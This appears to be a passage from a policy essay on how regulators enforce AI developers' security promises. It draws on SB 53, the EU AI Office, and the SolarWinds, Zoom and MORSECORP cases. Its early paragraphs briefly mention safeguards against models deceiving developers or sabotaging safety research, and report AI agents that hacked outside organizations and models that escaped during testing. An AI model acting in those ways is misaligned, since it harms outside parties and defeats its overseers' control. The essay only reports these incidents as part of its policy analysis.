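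The first prominent dispute under SB 53 began in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The model had reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, not to prevent theft of its weights, but breaking a promise to secure weights would raise the same legal question.

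OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, whose wording it called "ambiguous", according to Fortune. The model's safety report had said the extra safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods. If the wording was ambiguous, the framework was unclear on a point that decided whether OpenAI could release the model. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the law, and it doesn't appear to have brought a case since.

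The California Attorney General's ability to detect violations depends on the office's staff. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Without such people, the office would have trouble telling whether a developer has a working egress limit or only a diagram of one.

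The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, Mätzler reports. It asked providers of the most advanced models additional questions about their duties, which include security. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

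Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. This judgment is a useful warning because the Office can demand more, but it isn't a finding that either company broke the law. No fine or recall appears to have followed.

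Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. They are in doubt because the models escaped during testing, and similar doubts could arise if a thief took an unreleased model from a research cluster. Companies that signed the Code would find it harder to argue that the Act does not apply, since they promised to protect models throughout their life cycle.

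In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, criticize the Act's reliance on industry self-regulation and doubt that governments have the expertise and money to enforce it. A large maximum fine won't deter a developer that expects years of talks first.

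### SolarWinds and its security statement

A case over the security page on SolarWinds' website shows how hard it can be to punish a false claim. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 the public learned that hackers working for Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in its updates, which up to 18,000 customers had installed.

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. Since 2017, SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" describing its password rules and the limits on what its employees could access. The SEC alleged that staff often ignored the password rules and that far too many had administrator rights. It cited evidence including internal messages and presentations that contradicted the statement.

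In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the claims about the Security Statement continue, particularly those on passwords and access. He rejected the argument that the page was irrelevant to investors because the company had written it for customers, since investors could read it too. He dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he considered those statements "corporate puffery", boasts too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

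The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and can't bring them again. SolarWinds and Brown paid it nothing, and no court decided whether the Security Statement was false. The SEC said its decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Shareholders had already obtained a $26 million settlement in a separate lawsuit, so the statement was still expensive. But a developer looking only at the SEC's case would see a dismissal without penalty eight years after the statement was published.

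### Zoom's encryption and a contractor's score

Regulators have had more success when a company made an exact claim. In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which pursues companies that deceive consumers, accused the video-call company Zoom of falsely advertising "end-to-end" encryption. The term means that only the people on a call can decrypt it, but Zoom kept keys that could have let the company decrypt calls too. Zoom settled without admitting the allegations or paying the FTC a fine. It had to stop misrepresenting its security, set up a security program and submit to an independent assessment every two years.

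Officials can use general laws against deception to pursue deceptive claims about AI, as the FTC did with claims about video calls. The Florida Attorney General has already sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

The False Claims Act covers people who cheat the US government and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 for its compliance with federal cybersecurity rules, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in 2022 that the correct score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until the following year, three months after the government demanded documents. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received about $850,000.

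An AI developer that sells to the federal government could face a similar case if it lied about security that its contract required. But the contract, like an audit, might not cover the research clusters.

### Why liability can make claims vaguer

Engelmayer's ruling gives companies a reason to be vague. He let the case proceed on the claims about passwords and access but not on the general boasts. A cautious lawyer might advise an AI developer to replace "Every access to the weights needs two people" with "We use industry-leading access controls". All 200 developers in the earlier example could safely publish the second sentence, so it would leave a reader's estimate at 50 percent.

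SB 53 adds to the temptation to write vague promises because it punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks but sets no minimum standard for those frameworks. A developer that makes fifty exact promises can break the law in many more ways than one that promises only "appropriate measures." OpenAI's defense of GPT-5.3-Codex shows that unclear wording can also help a company after it is accused of breaking a promise.

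Liability can also discourage employees from putting security warnings in writing. After the SEC used SolarWinds' own presentations against it, a security engineer elsewhere might hesitate to write "anyone in this team can copy the weights" in an email, and the company would then be less likely to fix the problem. Protecting honest internal warnings would reduce this effect, as would smaller penalties for companies that promptly correct false statements.

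MORSECORP couldn't give a vague answer, because the government had asked for a number and specified how to calculate it. A consultant could then repeat the calculation and show that the number was wrong. Penalties are most likely to improve disclosures about AI when someone other than the developer chooses the questions. New York's new office could ask every large developer for the same few figures on the security of its model weights.

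Exact claims that a developer keeps despite legal risk deserve somewhat more trust. If its lawyers have removed most of the numbers from a security page but left "100 percent of accounts with access to weights require a physical security key", they probably asked for evidence of that claim first. Readers can compare old and new versions of a page to see which claims were kept.

### Confidential reports in place of public detail

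Developers can tell a regulator security details that would help a thief if published. Under the Code, the AI Office gets an unredacted report when a company puts a model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office agrees and has an interim report. Only national security law can justify redactions. The report must list all the security measures and explain how they would stop the attackers the company named, including how far they follow RAND's recommendations. Officials can use it to check whether a public promise has hidden exceptions, which is much harder for an ordinary reader.

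Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, because customers can't hold a long list of reported failures against them. California's lawmakers gave a different reason for exempting incident reports from the state's public records law. They found that disclosure could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

Secret reports to a regulator help outsiders only if the regulator reads them, understands them and acts. Airport screening failed undercover tests for years while officials had the results and passengers had no way to know. A regulator's files would also attract thieves, as an outside reviewer's notes would.

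The two states plan to publish little of what they receive. Annual summaries of incidents, without developers' names, are due in California starting January 1, 2027, and in New York starting in 2028. A regulator could safely publish more. For each developer, it could state when it last checked the security report against actual records, which systems it examined, and whether the public claims were accurate. If it found that a developer's claim of "two people for every access" left out 14 automated accounts, it could require a correction without naming the accounts.
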